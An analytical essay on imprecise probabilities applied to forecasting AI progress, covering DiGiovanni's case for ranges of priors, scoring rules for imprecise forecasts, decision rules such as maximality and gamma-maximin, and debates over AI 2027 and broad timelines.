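DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that a single probability can be arbitrary when considerations conflict. His example is whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends or cripples humanity. A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. But it could also bind only the careful developers, or come too early, when AI systems are too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to help. Someone might compare reference classes, consult people she respects and still be unable to say which effect is more likely. She doesn't think the two are equally likely either. If forced to answer, she would say a pause lowers the risk, but that answer would feel arbitrary to her.

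The hazard rate for a later plateau (P1) is a similar case. A forecaster could consider how long other technologies kept improving, when developers might run out of money or text, and how often new techniques have arrived in time. Suppose she can then rule out 0.01 and 2 per year but has no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.3. Under P1, the chance of a plateau by the end of 2028 is 18% at the lower hazard and 45% at the higher one. She could report 30%, but she couldn't justify choosing it over 25% or 35%.

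DiGiovanni uses "belief" to mean the weight a person gives a possibility because of how plausible it seems, not the odds she would accept in a bet or the number she would publish. He thinks that for some questions the evidence and the principles for weighing it don't determine one precise number, so more thought might not help. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) distinguishes this problem from the difficulty of choosing a number, since a difficult calculation can still have one right answer.

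### Small pieces of evidence

A forecaster with a range of priors responds differently to weak evidence than one with a single prior. Suppose one forecaster gives C and P1 even odds. Four months of growth on trend favours C by a factor of at most 1.11, which would raise her probability of C from 50% to about 53%. She now thinks C is more likely than P1. Her colleague holds a range of prior ratios of C to P1, from 1/4 to 3, so his posterior ratios run from about 0.28 to 3.3. Even after updating every prior in his range, he can't say which hypothesis is more likely.

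DiGiovanni calls this insensitivity to mild sweetening. In his example, a person gives a little weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of pausing AI. The number later rises to 40,000, which is some further evidence for a pause. If she had no idea beforehand whether a pause would help, he thinks the extra signatures shouldn't settle it. An ideal reasoner would change her verdict once the evidence had raised every prior in her set to at least 50%, but he says that point is vague for a human.

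Holding a range leads to insensitivity, but insensitivity doesn't prove that anyone should hold a range. A forecaster with a single but unstable probability might also be unmoved by 6,000 signatures, because another hour of thought could move her estimate by ten percentage points. The two cases differ when she has no time for more thought. With a single probability of 50%, she should then lean slightly towards the pause, whereas with a range she still shouldn't lean either way.

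### Vague endpoints

DiGiovanni prefers a range of priors to a single prior because a range involves fewer arbitrary choices, though he accepts that both endpoints are arbitrary. He compares the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable priors to that of a heap of sand, where no particular grain makes the difference, and he doubts that any formal model can represent beliefs this vague exactly.

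In the comments under the same post, DiGiovanni distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. "Epistemic arbitrariness" means favouring one way of weighing the evidence without a reason. "Formalization arbitrariness" means having to give exact numbers for a belief that is not exact. He thinks a precise prior has both problems and a range has only the second. One commenter objects that deciding how much support a prior needs to be included in the range also depends on intuition. DiGiovanni agrees that the weights on different principles are fuzzy, but does not think this is a reason to prefer a single number.

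Vagueness about the lower bound matters more the closer that bound is to the break-even prior ratio. For C against a plateau that has already begun (P0), a Bayes factor of 7.4 puts the break-even ratio at 0.135, so lower bounds of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 all give a verdict for C. A Bayes factor of 2.9 puts it at 0.34, so a lower bound of 0.35 gives a verdict for C but one of 0.3 gives no verdict. A forecaster who can't say whether 0.3 is a reasonable prior ratio then has no verdict either.

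*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, argues that if no sharp line separates plausible from implausible priors, treating all the plausible ones alike seems wrong too. A commenter on DiGiovanni's original post mentions a possible compromise by Halpern and Leung, who give each prior a weight between 0 and 1 and revise the weights according to how well each prior predicted the evidence. The weights don't have to add up to 1 and are not probabilities that a prior is correct.

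Suppose the sceptic, who gives C 20% against P0, and the enthusiast, who gives it 75%, both start with a weight of 1. A full doubling in four months favours C by a Bayes factor of 7.4, and the enthusiast's prior gave that result about 2.5 times the probability that the sceptic's did. The sceptic's weight therefore falls to about 0.39. The analyst can keep the sceptic's prior in the set and still record that it predicted worse. But ignoring priors with very low weights requires a cutoff, which brings back the problem of the sharp line.

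### Which priors to include

A range can also be too wide. Some Bayesians hold that a person with no relevant evidence should admit every probability from 0 to 1. Rinard objects in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this conflicts with plausible judgments about which of two claims is more likely, and that in some cases it prevents learning. Suppose a forecaster gives the full range to "the time horizon stops growing next month", and compares that with drawing a white ball from an urn of 99 white balls and one black one. She can't say that the white ball is more likely, because some of her priors give the halt in growth a probability of 99.9%, yet anyone who has looked at the record would say that it is. Rinard conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific, which fits DiGiovanni's view of the endpoints.

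In DiGiovanni's online *AMA* in July 2026, someone posting on behalf of the AI model Claude asked how to decide which priors belong in the set, and suggested including either every prior that the evidence doesn't exclude or only those that some specific consideration supports. DiGiovanni accepted neither standard exactly. He recommended choosing a prior much as a precise Bayesian would, and including all the candidates wherever the choice among them seems arbitrary. He added that nobody, including precise Bayesians, has a complete standard for setting probabilities.

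The question also included a test case from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side. For every coin with a given chance of landing grey, the urn holds another with the same chance of landing black. You draw one coin and flip it. You know almost nothing about the chance for your coin, but DiGiovanni agrees with Joyce that the probability of grey is exactly 1/2, because the mix of coins is symmetric between the two colours. Ignorance of the chances therefore isn't enough to justify a range. Nothing about AI creates a similar symmetry between C and P0. Under one, the horizon doubles every four months, and under the other it stays constant.

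The catch-all is harder. In its question, Claude suggested treating unknown possibilities symmetrically unless a forecaster has a known reason not to. DiGiovanni replied that a forecaster can have such a reason without knowing what the possibilities are. For example, people may be more likely to think of hypotheses that interest them, so the ones they have missed might not balance out. In forecasts of the time horizon, the catch-all includes growth both faster and slower than C. Splitting it evenly assumes that the two are equally likely, and METR's recent evidence of two upward changes of slope counts against that. This evidence doesn't determine the right split, but it is a reason to try several.

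### The exchange over *AI 2027*

DiGiovanni applied the argument to AI timelines in an online exchange with Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. He objected to the forecasters' use of intuition to set their model's parameters. He said that forecasters get little feedback on whether their intuitions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are right, and that well-informed people continue to disagree. His objection applies even to wide distributions, because a distribution can spread over many decades and still have a median that someone chose without a good reason.

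DiGiovanni described a modeller who tries to estimate the median of some parameter and thinks of 40, then wonders whether it should be 50. The modeller can find reasons for each number, and reasons for different ways of weighing those reasons. DiGiovanni would include 40, 50 and the numbers in between rather than choose one.

Even so, not every number is acceptable. DiGiovanni said that if he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as a median date for AGI, he would trust his sense that progress is too fast for 2060. He relies on that intuition because he thinks it summarises what he has learned from research on timelines, along with projections that seemed conservative to him. A newcomer with the same hunch would not have that justification.

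The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence in the 2022 survey of AI researchers was 2060. That survey is old and asked about a somewhat different event, but many respondents knew the field well. Someone who wants to exclude 2060 should therefore name the evidence since 2022 that makes it unreasonable, not just say they have read a lot. I think this is a good way to justify an outer limit, though it may not persuade others.

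Another participant objected that DiGiovanni was really arguing against having probabilities for unprecedented events. DiGiovanni denied this. He still wants probabilities, but thinks the range should widen gradually as a situation becomes less like past ones. The objector answered that a range of numbers isn't a number, and that DiGiovanni was in effect refusing to give a median. That is true, and it is a problem if a reader needs one date to plan around.

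Lifland agreed that nobody can pin the parameters down precisely and that much of the disagreement will persist, but he didn't think this made the work less valuable, because its value lay in offering new frameworks for thinking about timelines. He saw much of the forecast as a way for the forecasters to explain their reasoning more openly than they could without numbers. DiGiovanni replied that if their beliefs ought to be imprecise, an imprecise numerical forecast would be even more open, and that precise distributions used only as illustrations could mislead people.

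Lifland is right that precise models help people argue productively. titotal could find specific mistakes in the *AI 2027* model because the forecasters had published exact assumptions, and correcting the mistakes changed the forecast. But the forecasters could publish a precise model with more than one set of inputs, for example by running it with a median of 40 and then with a median of 50.

The effect would depend on what the parameter is. Suppose it is the horizon, in months of human work, that an AI needs to count as a superhuman coder. Going from 40 to 50 adds about a third of a doubling, which delays the date by 1.3 months at C's rate. If the parameter is instead the number of calendar months a last step takes, the same change delays the date by ten months. The modeller can ignore his indecision in the first case but should report it in the second.

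### Putting weights on the priors

Some critics think that a set of priors is only an unfinished calculation. *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 competition entry that discusses DiGiovanni's work, uses a range of 0.45 to 0.65 for the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the person thinks some numbers in that range are more plausible than others, she could give each a weight. The weighted average would be a single probability:

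$$P(E) = \int p\,w(p)\,dp$$

where *w*(*p*) is the weight on each probability *p* and the weights add up to one. With equal weights, the range becomes 0.55.

Weighting the priors in a range equally raises the cube factory problem again, because the result depends on the scale used. For C against P1, the prior ratio runs from 1/4 to 3. Spreading the weight evenly over probabilities gives C an average probability of 47.5%. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio gives 46.8%, and over the ratio itself, 57.7%. Whether C starts out more probable than P1 therefore depends on the choice of scale, and DiGiovanni argues that nothing makes one of these choices the right one. Averaging over the scales would require weights for them too.

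Unequal weights based on intuition are a better idea, but DiGiovanni expects the same indecision to return when the forecaster chooses the weights. If each prior represents a different way of weighing the considerations, and the forecaster has no reason to prefer any of them, a weighted average conceals that fact. Gregory Lewis, a critic of imprecise probabilities whom DiGiovanni quotes, accepts that if someone really has no view of the relative plausibility of the priors, suspending judgment seems rational when the priors lead to different conclusions. But he thinks people nearly always have some view, however rough.

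The two positions leave out an intermediate case. Suppose the person in the pause example has only two priors, at 0.45 and 0.65, and gives the higher one a weight between 0.3 and 0.7. The average then lies between 0.51 and 0.59. She still has no single probability, but she now thinks a pause is more likely than not to reduce the risk. If the weight could be as low as 0.2, the average could be 0.49 and she could not draw that conclusion. A forecaster with rough views about which priors are more plausible should use them to narrow the set, even if they don't reduce it to one prior.

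### Forced guesses

A forecaster would give a number if she were forced to. The writer Nate Soares has argued that every decision is a kind of bet, so people have to turn their uncertainty into definite odds when they act. On this view, the forecaster's forced guess reveals a precise belief she already had.

DiGiovanni agrees that she would give a number but denies that it is her belief, because she was told to choose one and couldn't suspend judgment. The guess may still be informative, and if so, she can treat it as evidence and update each prior in her set on it, but this doesn't reduce the set to the guess. He also points out that intuitions in unfamiliar areas can be systematically wrong, so she can't assume that hers leans towards the truth.

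This reply seems right about belief. A forecasting website that accepts only whole percentages can make a person enter 47%, but if she would have entered 55% the day before on the same evidence, we can infer little about a stable opinion from her entry. If she entered nearly the same number every time and would defend it against nearby ones, it would be more natural to say that she has a precise belief. How she should act on a range is a separate question about decision rules.

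A forecaster can also give a single probability and warn that it may change. An answer in the online thread *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* recommends trying this before resorting to a set of probabilities. For example, she might give a probability of 80% and add that there is an even chance it would change by at least a factor of two. This is a good first step because it is simple and compatible with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. It suits a forecaster who can defend her central estimate but expects it to move. If she can't defend that estimate, the warning doesn't solve her problem, since she still has to choose the 80%.

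### The track record of precise forecasts

Lewis argues mainly from evidence that people who give precise forecasts about world politics do better than chance, even on questions where they might have claimed to have no idea. In December 2017, after almost no research, he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did. One success proves little, but he reports that his forecasts as a whole, and the median forecaster's on the same questions, also beat chance. He concludes that similar guesses about harder questions should be better than nothing.

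The record also suggests how much precision is useful. According to Lewis, rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest 10% makes them measurably less accurate, while rounding to the nearest 5% does not. He suspects that finer rounding also reduces accuracy, but too little to detect. For such questions, a range as wide as 20% to 75% would therefore discard a lot of knowledge.

DiGiovanni replies that showing that precise forecasts beat random ones doesn't show that they beat ranges. He also knows of no evidence that forecasters benefit from arbitrarily many decimal places. His most important reply is that success in one area has to carry over to another. He cites Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts for decades and wrote that nobody has shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. In Tetlock's research, experts' accuracy fell towards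 chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

DiGiovanni's view that ranges should widen gradually answers the objection that no record ever carries over exactly. Good forecasts up to 2025 don't prove that the same people will do well in 2027, yet most of us would trust them. In *Cluelessness* he says that a deep understanding of the mechanisms involved and a consistent record of success in similar situations can justify trusting an intuition, and both come in degrees.

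The track-record argument is therefore stronger for some AI forecasts than for others. C ends in 2028, and METR's next readings will arrive within months, which is about as far ahead as the questions on which forecasters have done well. A median date for AGI in the 2040s is well beyond that. Even for the near future, we can't tell from the record whose number to use. In the pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters had the better general record, the experts knew more about AI, and the two groups disagreed.

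### Whether imprecision needs a special reason

Another critic told DiGiovanni that imprecise probabilities seemed ad hoc, and that he had seen no compelling reason to add them to Bayesian reasoning. DiGiovanni asked for the critic's prior that a superintelligence originating on Earth would, a thousand years from now, have roughly the same values as people alive today, and why that number alone represented what the critic knew. In DiGiovanni's view, anyone who says that one prior captures a person's state of knowledge is making the stronger claim and should defend it.

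Clifton points out in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that nobody says the chance of rain is 0.50496847. If most people would find such a precise belief unreasonable, he argues, they already accept some imprecision and only have to decide how much. As early as 1971, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that most subjective probabilities belong "only to some interval of values" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

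Clifton's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a precise Bayesian can say that the later digits of a probability exist in principle but aren't worth working out, just as a traveller who says a town is 50 km away doesn't think the distance is vague. Elga's argument survives too, because it concerns perfectly rational agents. He uses a series of bets to argue that such agents would always have precise probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks what an ideal agent would believe doesn't settle what people with limited time and knowledge should believe. Still, the weather example shifts the burden of proof onto people who give precise forecasts. Someone who reports a 43% chance of a plateau in AI progress should be able to say why it isn't 33% or why the difference doesn't matter.

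Another commenter on *Should you go with your best guess?* argued that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, because mathematicians have proved that no single prior works well in every possible world. He expected the same to be true of sets of priors, though he knew of no proof. He may be right, but since his argument applies to single priors too, it doesn't favor them over a range. It does give anyone who uses a range reason to state which choices went into it.

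### Conditions for a defensible range

An analyst can defend a conclusion drawn from a range of priors if six conditions hold. This list is a synthesis, since no published work sets out all six together. Three come from the literature on robust and imprecise Bayesian methods: the likelihoods are bounded, the analyst keeps every admissible prior, and the analyst claims a verdict only if all those priors lead to it. The other three adapt more general advice to forecasts of AI progress.

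1. The hypotheses must concern the same measure over the same period, and each must give the data a likelihood, because otherwise there is no Bayes factor. A range of published AI dates breaks this condition if it runs from one forecaster's median for a superhuman coder to another's for the full automation of labour.

2. Forecasters must agree on the likelihoods, or at least on bounds for them, because the interval rule gives nothing useful if the Bayes factor could be anything. Someone who says only that growth will stop at some unknown ceiling breaks this condition. With no limit on how widely the possible ceilings are spread, the factor for that hypothesis over P0 can be as close to zero as anyone likes.

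3. Each bound on the prior needs a stated reason, and the analyst must fix it before seeing the result. Suppose a factor of 2.9 for C against P0 gives no verdict with a lower bound of 1/4. An analyst who then raises the bound to 0.4 gets a verdict for C, but the verdict comes from the change.

A similar problem arises with Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. For any finite data, someone can find an odd programming language that makes the data look simple and leads to wild predictions about what comes next, as noted in the appendix to DiGiovanni's post, written mostly by Jesse Clifton. A commenter replied that the method requires choosing the language before seeing any data. Forecasters in 2026 have all seen the existing record, so they can't do this for it, but they can fix their bounds before METR's next reading.

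4. The analysis must include an explicit catch-all, with a range for its probability. Otherwise it can miss the failure of all the named hypotheses. Suppose the horizon doubles every eight months, and after a year it is 1.5 doublings above the start. C predicted three doublings and P0 predicted none, so the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1 and C's range stays at 20% to 75%. But with an error of half a doubling, steady growth at the slower rate would have made that reading 90 times as likely as either hypothesis did. An analyst without a catch-all would report that nothing had changed.

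5. No prior may leave the set because of the answer it gives. Under the standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the updated set contains every earlier prior that gave the evidence a probability above zero. After a year on trend, for example, prior ratios from 1/4 to 3 give no verdict between C and P1. An analyst could produce one by dismissing every ratio below 0.75 as too pessimistic, but only someone who already favoured C would accept it. Discarding priors that predicted the data badly is a different method, and it is defensible if the analyst chose the threshold beforehand.

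6. The analyst may claim a verdict only if every admissible prior supports it. If some priors disagree, any claim that the majority is right depends on weights that the forecasters haven't agreed on. In the first example of an AI system passing a test, the colleague's medians ran from 2035 to 2042, and even weights gave 2038. A headline that the system will probably pass by 2038 would be true on some of his priors and false on others. All of them make a pass more likely than not by the end of 2042, so that is the earliest date for which he can make the claim.

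## Scoring imprecise forecasts and acting on them

A forecaster who reports a range of probabilities avoids choosing one number arbitrarily. But a range is harder to score afterwards than a single number, and harder to act on, which people often have to do before the outcome is known.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a standard way to grade probabilities in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the Brier score is

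$$(p - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives continued scaling (C) 70% scores 0.09 if C turns out true and 0.49 if it turns out false. Someone who says 50% about everything always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes *q* but reports *p* expects to score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

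The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected score is best when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, and a worse score of 0.28 from reporting 80%. A scoring rule like this one, in which only an honest report gets the best expected score, is called strictly proper.

Now suppose the forecaster has a range of probabilities. After a year of progress on trend, the interval rule gave posterior ratios from 0.34 to 4.05 for C against P1, a plateau that begins later. If C and P1 are the only possibilities, the probability of C is between 25% and 80%.

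The obvious ways of grading this range all fail. If the grader uses the most accurate number in the range, anyone can get a perfect score by reporting 0% to 100%. If the grader uses the least accurate number, any single number inside the range does better than the whole range, so nobody should report a range. Averaging the scores evenly across the range also discourages reporting one, because the result is always 0.025 worse than the score of the midpoint, 52.5%. If the grader scores only the midpoint, a range from 5% to 100% gets the same score as one from 25% to 80%.

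### The impossibility results

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) help explain these failures in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, which shows that no real-valued score is strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. The usual statement of the result, which cites their 2012 journal paper, also assumes that the score is continuous, so a tiny change in the range can't make the score jump.

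*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield, 2017) gives a short proof of a related conclusion. The proof assumes that accuracy is a number from 0 to 1, such as one minus the Brier score, and that it changes smoothly as a single probability changes. It also assumes that no coherent belief, precise or imprecise, is dominated. A belief is dominated if some other belief is at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in at least one case.

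Suppose the range from 25% to 80% gets an accuracy of 0.84 if C is true. A single forecast of 60% also gets 0.84 if C is true, and it gets 0.64 if C is false. If the range got more than 0.64 when C is false, it would dominate the 60% forecast, and if it got less, the 60% forecast would dominate it. Neither is allowed, so the range must get exactly 0.64. The same argument works for any other starting accuracy, because smoothness guarantees that some single probability gets that accuracy if C is true. Every range is therefore as accurate as some single probability, whether C is true or false.

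One objection is that a range should have a range of accuracies instead of one number. Schoenfield addresses this for ranges centred on 50%, such as 5% to 95% for a coin whose chance of heads could be anywhere between those limits. If accuracy depends only on the truth and on how confident someone is in each outcome, this range must be equally accurate whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so must a flat 50%. If one of the two forecasts were more accurate than the other for heads, it would therefore be more accurate for tails too, and would dominate the other. This argument doesn't cover ranges that aren't centred on 50%, such as 25% to 80%.

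Schoenfield concludes that accuracy can't require anyone to hold a range. But if the range from 5% to 95% is never less accurate than 50%, accuracy also can't require anyone to give 50% to a coin they know to be fair. Even permitting ranges is therefore a problem for people who think all rational requirements come from accuracy.

Some defenders of ranges object that the theorem covers only claims about heads and tails, and that a precise forecaster can do worse on claims about how often the coin lands heads. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with some decision rules, favour ranges. This is rather weak support for the hope that ranges would make AI forecasts more accurate.

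### Grading accuracy and honesty separately

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) suggest that the assumption to give up is strict immodesty, the requirement that a rational person regard her own belief as the only rational one. If Jules gives rain a 90% chance and Jim gives it 90.1%, strict immodesty obliges each to think the other irrational. Mild immodesty requires only that each find their own belief rational. Dropping continuity instead doesn't help much, because the score would have to jump almost everywhere, and allowing infinite scores doesn't help either.

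Mild immodesty alone would allow silly scores, such as giving every forecast a 7. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler therefore add some common-sense conditions. If every number in one range is closer to the truth than every number in another, the first range must score better. Adding numbers that are further from the truth than everything already in the range can't improve the score, and adding numbers that are closer can't worsen it. They prove that any score meeting all their conditions must give a range the same score as some single number between its ends, such as the midpoint.

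They acknowledge that scoring a range by its midpoint is useless for finding out what someone really believes, since a range of 0% to 100% scores the same as a flat 50%. They don't think this counts against ranges, because a range is meant to show the quality of the evidence. Someone who has flipped a coin many times and judged it fair has better evidence than someone who has never seen it, even if 50% is equally accurate for both.

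A reasonable way to score an AI forecast given as a range is to have the forecaster name a single number in advance and grade that number for accuracy. The width of the range can then be judged by the reasons given for its ends. The forecaster doesn't have to believe the named number, and a good score for it doesn't show that the range was well chosen.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, found a way to reward an honest range by involving the person who will use it. They first confirm that if every prior in the forecaster's set has to favour the honest report at least weakly, the only scores that qualify give every forecast the same result. They then let the user choose at random, after seeing the report, how to combine the ends of the range.

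Suppose the user will draw a weight λ evenly between 0 and 1 and grade the number

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lower end} + \lambda\times\text{upper end}$$

with the Brier score. If the user always used λ = ½ and announced it beforehand, our forecaster could report a flat 52.5% and lose nothing. With a random λ, she has to get both ends right. Reporting 40% to 80% instead of 25% to 80% would worsen her expected score by 0.0075. This is a small penalty, but it makes honesty the best policy. (In the version by Singh and colleagues, the forecaster gets a share of what the user gains from the resulting decision.)

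One drawback of the method is that the forecaster has to judge her prospects by applying the user's λ to her range, although she may have no reason of her own to combine her priors that way. The method also requires the user's decision to be fine-grained. If the only choice is whether to buy a precaution, many different ranges lead to the same choice, and the forecaster has no incentive to distinguish between them.

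### What resolved AI forecasts show

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people forecast AI progress and risks to humanity's survival. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Their Brier scores on this question are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the domain experts, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

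Forecasts based on METR's old seven-month doubling time and on the logistic curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani both underestimated the time horizons measured in early 2026.

Such results don't establish that sceptics' priors were wrong. The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result favours the experts' way of forecasting by that factor. If four independent questions each gave the same factor, the combined factor would be almost 190. But questions about AI benchmarks are not independent. If all four depended on whether developers would find something like reasoning training, the combined factor could stay close to 3.7.

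The forecasts also don't separate a forecaster's prior from their view of the evidence. A superforecaster who gave the medal a 2.3% chance gets the same score whether they doubted that AI would progress quickly or expected quick progress but thought the Olympiad unusually hard for machines.

The medal is almost no evidence about anyone's prior for P1, because P1 matches C until the plateau starts. Someone convinced that progress will stop in 2028 could have forecast the medal as confidently as any supporter of C.

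A good record can mislead too. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. Even afterwards, the Brier score barely separates them. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the total penalty is 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1 for the one who said 0%. A logarithmic score, which bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would give the forecaster who said 0% an infinite penalty.

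The essay also cites a study in which experts forecast slow changes in world politics 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07. It in effect calls this score "not terrible", but the score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 5% of the changes asked about happen, a forecaster who always says 5% averages 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

Some forecasts can't be usefully scored against outcomes. Nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly forecasting human extinction. According to the essay, a forecaster paid for accuracy also has little reason to predict unimaginable wealth, because the payment would be worth so little if the prediction came true. A high forecast may also lead people to prevent the event. For these questions, the value of a forecast has to come from the decisions it helps with.

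### Three decision rules

Suppose that C and P1 are the only possibilities, that the probability of C ranges from 25% to 80% across the set of priors, and that an organisation will lose 100 if C is true. A precaution that costs 10 prevents the whole loss. Without it, the expected loss is 100 × P(C), so the precaution is worth taking whenever P(C) is above 10%. That holds for every prior in the set, so the organisation can decide without settling the dispute between the sceptic and the enthusiast.

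If the precaution costs 50, it pays only when P(C) is above 0.50, and the priors disagree. Different decision rules then give different advice:

- **Maximality** rejects an option only if some other option is better under every prior in the set.
- **E-admissibility** allows an option only if it is best under at least one prior.
- **Gamma-maximin** compares the worst expected result of each option across the set and picks the option whose worst result is least bad.

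We need a third option to distinguish the first two rules. Suppose the organisation can also pay 28 for a partial precaution that halves the loss.

| Option | Expected cost if P(C) is 25% | Expected cost if P(C) is 80% | Maximality | E-admissibility | Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 25 | 80 | allowed | allowed | rejected |
| Partial precaution | 40.5 | 68 | allowed | rejected | rejected |
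| Full precaution | 50 | 50 | allowed | allowed | chosen |

The partial precaution beats doing nothing only when P(C) is above 0.56, and it beats the full precaution only when P(C) is below 0.44. It is therefore never the best option, but maximality allows it because neither alternative beats it under every prior. This seems too lenient. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the full precaution and doing nothing would have an expected cost 3 lower than the partial precaution under every prior. If the organisation is willing to toss a coin, maximality therefore rejects the partial precaution too.

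Under both maximality and E-admissibility, the organisation may either buy the full precaution or do nothing. Singh and colleagues describe this as indecision, which the user has to resolve by some further choice. Gamma-maximin always gives an answer here, but it depends entirely on one end of the range. The organisation would pay up to 80 for the precaution, exactly as if it were sure that P(C) was 80%.

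This can go wrong when the organisation makes several decisions. Suppose it will also lose 100 if P1 is true, perhaps because it has ordered equipment that a plateau would make useless, and that full protection against each loss costs 60. The probability of P1 runs from 20% to 75%. If the organisation applies gamma-maximin to each decision separately, it buys both precautions, because each costs 60, which is less than the worst-case expected losses of 80 and 75. It spends 120 in total. Buying neither would have lost it 100, because exactly one of the hypotheses is true.

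### Elga's objection

Elga's argument against imprecise probabilities uses the same kind of sequence. Suppose someone offers a forecaster two bets on C, one right after the other, and tells her about both beforehand.

| | C true | C false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

A forecaster with a single probability always takes at least one of the two bets, because A is worth taking when P(C) is below 60% and B when it is above 40%. For a forecaster whose range is 25% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $8.75, and that of B from −$3.75 to $10. Maximality and E-admissibility let her refuse A and then B, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Gamma-maximin is worse, because it requires her to refuse both bets. Elga thinks that a perfectly rational agent could never do this, and that no plausible rule for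 imprecise beliefs avoids the problem.

A natural reply is that she should choose a plan for both bets at once. Taking both is better than taking neither under every prior, so even maximality rules out refusing both. She may still take only A, only B or both. Elga objects that once she has refused A, she is in the same situation as someone who was offered only B. It seems odd that she must take B when the other person may refuse it, since neither can now take A.

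The reply is still good enough for most practical purposes. People and organisations often commit to plans, and they can review their precautions together instead of one at a time. The organisation in the previous example avoids losing 20 if it puts both precautions in one budget. Elga's objection to using a range still applies to an agent who can't plan ahead or stick to a plan.

### Acting on one broad distribution

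The main alternative is to use a single, wide distribution. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that when experts persistently disagree, a forecaster should use a broad distribution over dates, because a narrow one implies that many well-informed people have almost no chance of being right. His own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years from now. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

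People known for short timelines also have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord points out that this distribution gives a 28% chance of such AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

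Ord concludes that governments should prepare more for AI arriving early, when the world is least ready, and that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. In his example, a book needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI within those years, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

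In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt accepts that distributions should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He argues, among other reasons, that fewer people work on the problem now, that the near future is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at short timelines is usually useful if AI arrives later, while the reverse is less often true. He also gives short timelines more probability than Ord does, putting a 50% chance on fully automated AI research within five years. But much of this disagreement is about how much good a given project would do at each date, which people can't settle by adopting a broad distribution or a set of priors.

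A single distribution always gives an answer, which is its advantage over a range. In the example with C and P1, weighting the two ends of the range equally gives C a probability of 52.5%, so the precaution costing 50 is just worth buying. Putting 55% of the weight on the lower end reduces the probability to 49.75% and the precaution is no longer worth buying, so the answer is only as reliable as the forecaster's reasons for the weights.

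Much of Ord's advice doesn't need a precise distribution. Suppose the chance of transformative AI within five years could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The book then keeps 60% to 90% of its value. If it would otherwise do twice as much good as the author's next best project, and that project's benefits would come immediately, the book is the better choice under every prior in that range. Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best, and when it is, they can act without agreeing on a distribution.

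### Whether flawed models should guide choices

titotal, who found the mistakes in the *AI 2027* timelines model, also objects to people making serious life decisions because of it. He thinks they should choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and avoid plans that could backfire badly if the model is wrong.

Defenders of such models reply that doing nothing, like staying in the same job, also relies on some view of the future, usually an unstated one. They add that the decisions people actually made, such as saving more, putting off a PhD or moving into AI safety, are mostly reversible. Good models also take years to build and check, and those years aren't available if timelines are short.

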